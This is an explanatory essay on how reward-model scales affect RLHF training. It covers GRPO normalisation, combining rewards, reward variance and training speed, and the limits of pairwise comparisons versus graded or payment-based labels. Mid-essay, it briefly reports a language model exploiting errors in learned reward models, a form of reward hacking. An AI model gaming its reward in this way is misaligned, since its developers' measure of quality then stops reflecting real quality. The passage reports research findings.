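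A reward model with an unusual range of rewards can still produce good results. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with their Bradley-Terry model, whose rewards went as low as −33.5. The language model's Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 and its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 38.1 to 57.6, while its responses became about 27% longer. Their algorithm samples four responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, which removes any offset shared by all responses to that prompt.

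### Dividing by a group's spread

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, goes further and also removes the scale. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ by an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}+\epsilon},$$

which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) sets it to 0.0001. Multiplying every reward by the same number then has almost no effect. Even if the rewards have shrunk to a standard deviation of 0.001, the advantages keep 91% of their full size.

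This division also discards information that a developer may have paid for. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example in which two groups with rewards (0, 1) and (0, 2) get identical advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per group, only the sign of the reward difference remains, so the reward model acts as a pairwise judge whatever labels it was trained on. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of rewards within a prompt but still lose how the size of reward gaps differs between prompts. A prompt whose responses score 2.00 and 2.01 affects training as much as one whose responses score 0 and 4.

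Leaving out the division restores those differences. *GDPO* tested this on a sum of several rewards and found neither faster convergence nor better final performance, so the information lost by dividing may not always matter much.

Adding rewards requires a common scale, no matter how the developer uses the sum. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines one reward that lies between 0 and 1 with another whose size depends on the language model's vocabulary. When the developers added the two before normalising, the second reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the first, and accuracy fell. They solved this by normalising each reward within its group before adding them, as *GDPO* recommends.

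Normalising rewards separately puts them on the same scale but loses their relative importance. Suppose two responses have correctness rewards of 0 and 4 and brevity rewards of 0.1 and 0. Adding them gives 0.1 and 4, which clearly favours the second response. Normalising them separately gives each response one advantage of 0.71 and one of −0.71. With equal weights these cancel, and the language model learns nothing from the pair. If both rewards already have meaningful scales, it is probably better to add them before normalising.

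### Accurate rewards that barely differ

A reward model can rank perfectly and still train a language model very slowly. To see why, suppose the language model has one adjustable score for each response $y$, which determines the response's probability $\pi(y)$ through a softmax function. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to that score is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the language model's responses. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, every derivative is close to zero and the language model hardly changes.

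Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the rewards over the language model's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies $V$ by $c^2$. If a reward model shrinks every true reward gap to a tenth, $V$ falls to a hundredth and this lower bound rises by a factor of 4.6. For the simplified language model above, they also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast because it gives one very good response a far higher reward than the rest.

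Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models and treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the language model instead of UltraFeedback. They also compressed the true reward so that it ranked responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. They put all rewards on a common scale before training.

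| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the language model | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the language model | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the language model | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

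Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward did better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and could reverse as the language model exploited errors in the learned rewards.

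After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's responses. Averaging variance with accuracy on both kinds of response gave a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of reward models and one was compressed on purpose. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate. It produced the largest increase in its own reward but not in the true reward.

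If a reward model shrinks all rewards by the same factor, putting them on a common scale corrects the shrinkage, so uniform shrinkage can't be what slowed training with the compressed reward. A single multiplier can't correct uneven shrinkage, which could have a similar effect to the compression if it falls mainly on the features in which the language model's own responses differ, because the gaps between those responses' rewards would stay too small. Dividing by each group's standard deviation would widen the gaps but enlarge any contamination by the same factor. This is a plausible consequence of the two theories, but it still needs testing because Razin and colleagues didn't study minimum-norm fits.

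### Trading one prompt against another

Whitfill and Slocum argue that even perfect, unlimited comparisons can't identify the best language model. Suppose a developer has to choose between language models A and B, which differ on two prompts. When asked about a medicine, A gives the correct dose and B gives a dangerous one. When asked for a birthday message, B writes a slightly more charming one than A. Each language model wins one comparison. If the correct dose is worth 100 and the extra charm 0.2, A is better overall. But if the first prompt came from a trivia quiz and the correct dose were worth only 0.1, B would be better. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons must choose the same language model in both and be wrong in one.

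The argument requires a trade-off between prompts. If the developer could train a language model to respond better to both prompts, the order within each prompt would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during DPO and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that training trades some prompts against others, although a higher loss doesn't always mean a worse response. A limit on drift also forces trade-offs, because the language model can change only so much in total and should change most where the reward gaps are largest.

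Uncertain outcomes create the same problem within a single decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a choice between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky one that may win or lose. The risky action is best only if a win is worth at least 10. Raters who compare outcomes without error prefer a win to the safe result whenever the win is worth more than 0, so their comparisons can't show which action to take.

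Choosing between language models does not require a full set of absolute scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions always agree on which language model is better if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant that can differ between prompts. The overall scale and these constants can be arbitrary, but the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt must be comparable across prompts.

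Ratings from 0 to 4 provide this only roughly. A dangerous answer can score at most 4 points below a perfect one, which is only four times the gap between a 4 and a 3. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. This label measures the size of the difference between two responses, so it cancels prompt offsets as a plain comparison does. They collected these labels from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs, and the raters reported that each label took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

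### What inconsistent choices reveal

Defenders of binary comparisons can reply that real raters are inconsistent, and that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reward gap can be calculated from how often they choose each response. If raters choose the correct dose 99% of the time and the more charming message 73% of the time, the gaps are about 4.6 and 1. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that raters always choose the better response.

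Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies may not measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers a correct dose to a dangerous one, but nearly everyone also prefers a message without an obvious spelling mistake, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same reward gap. This objection is serious because collecting more comparisons would not answer it. They also object that preference data usually contain only one comparison of each pair. This objection is less serious because a reward model can pool similar pairs to estimate choice frequencies, as long as it doesn't fit every label exactly.

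Their data provide weaker evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. They observe that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, but the model assumes logistic noise in each choice, not a logistic distribution of gaps across pairs. They also report that a model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. But squared error also penalises a wrong overall scale, so part of that improvement might disappear if each model's predictions were multiplied by the constant that fits best.

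A more direct test used pairs of language models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and training on payments favoured the preferred model in most of those.

The benefit was smaller in ordinary training on human labels. The language model trained on payments favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and the one trained on comparisons did so 51.1% of the time. When larger payments counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The win rate on Arena Hard was 5.9% with payments and 3.8% with comparisons. In a simulation, using reward gaps instead of their signs raised the average true reward by 50%, but those gaps contained no error, so the simulation doesn't show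 that people can state the strength of a preference reliably. All three experiments changed the loss as well as the label.

Developers may be able to infer how strong a preference is without asking raters for a number. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses response times, because people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Since some raters are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons by response time only within groups, such as one rater's answers. It then trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the choice was faster. On synthetic data, it matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The response times were simulated on the assumption that stronger preferences lead to faster choices, so the reduction could be smaller with real raters.
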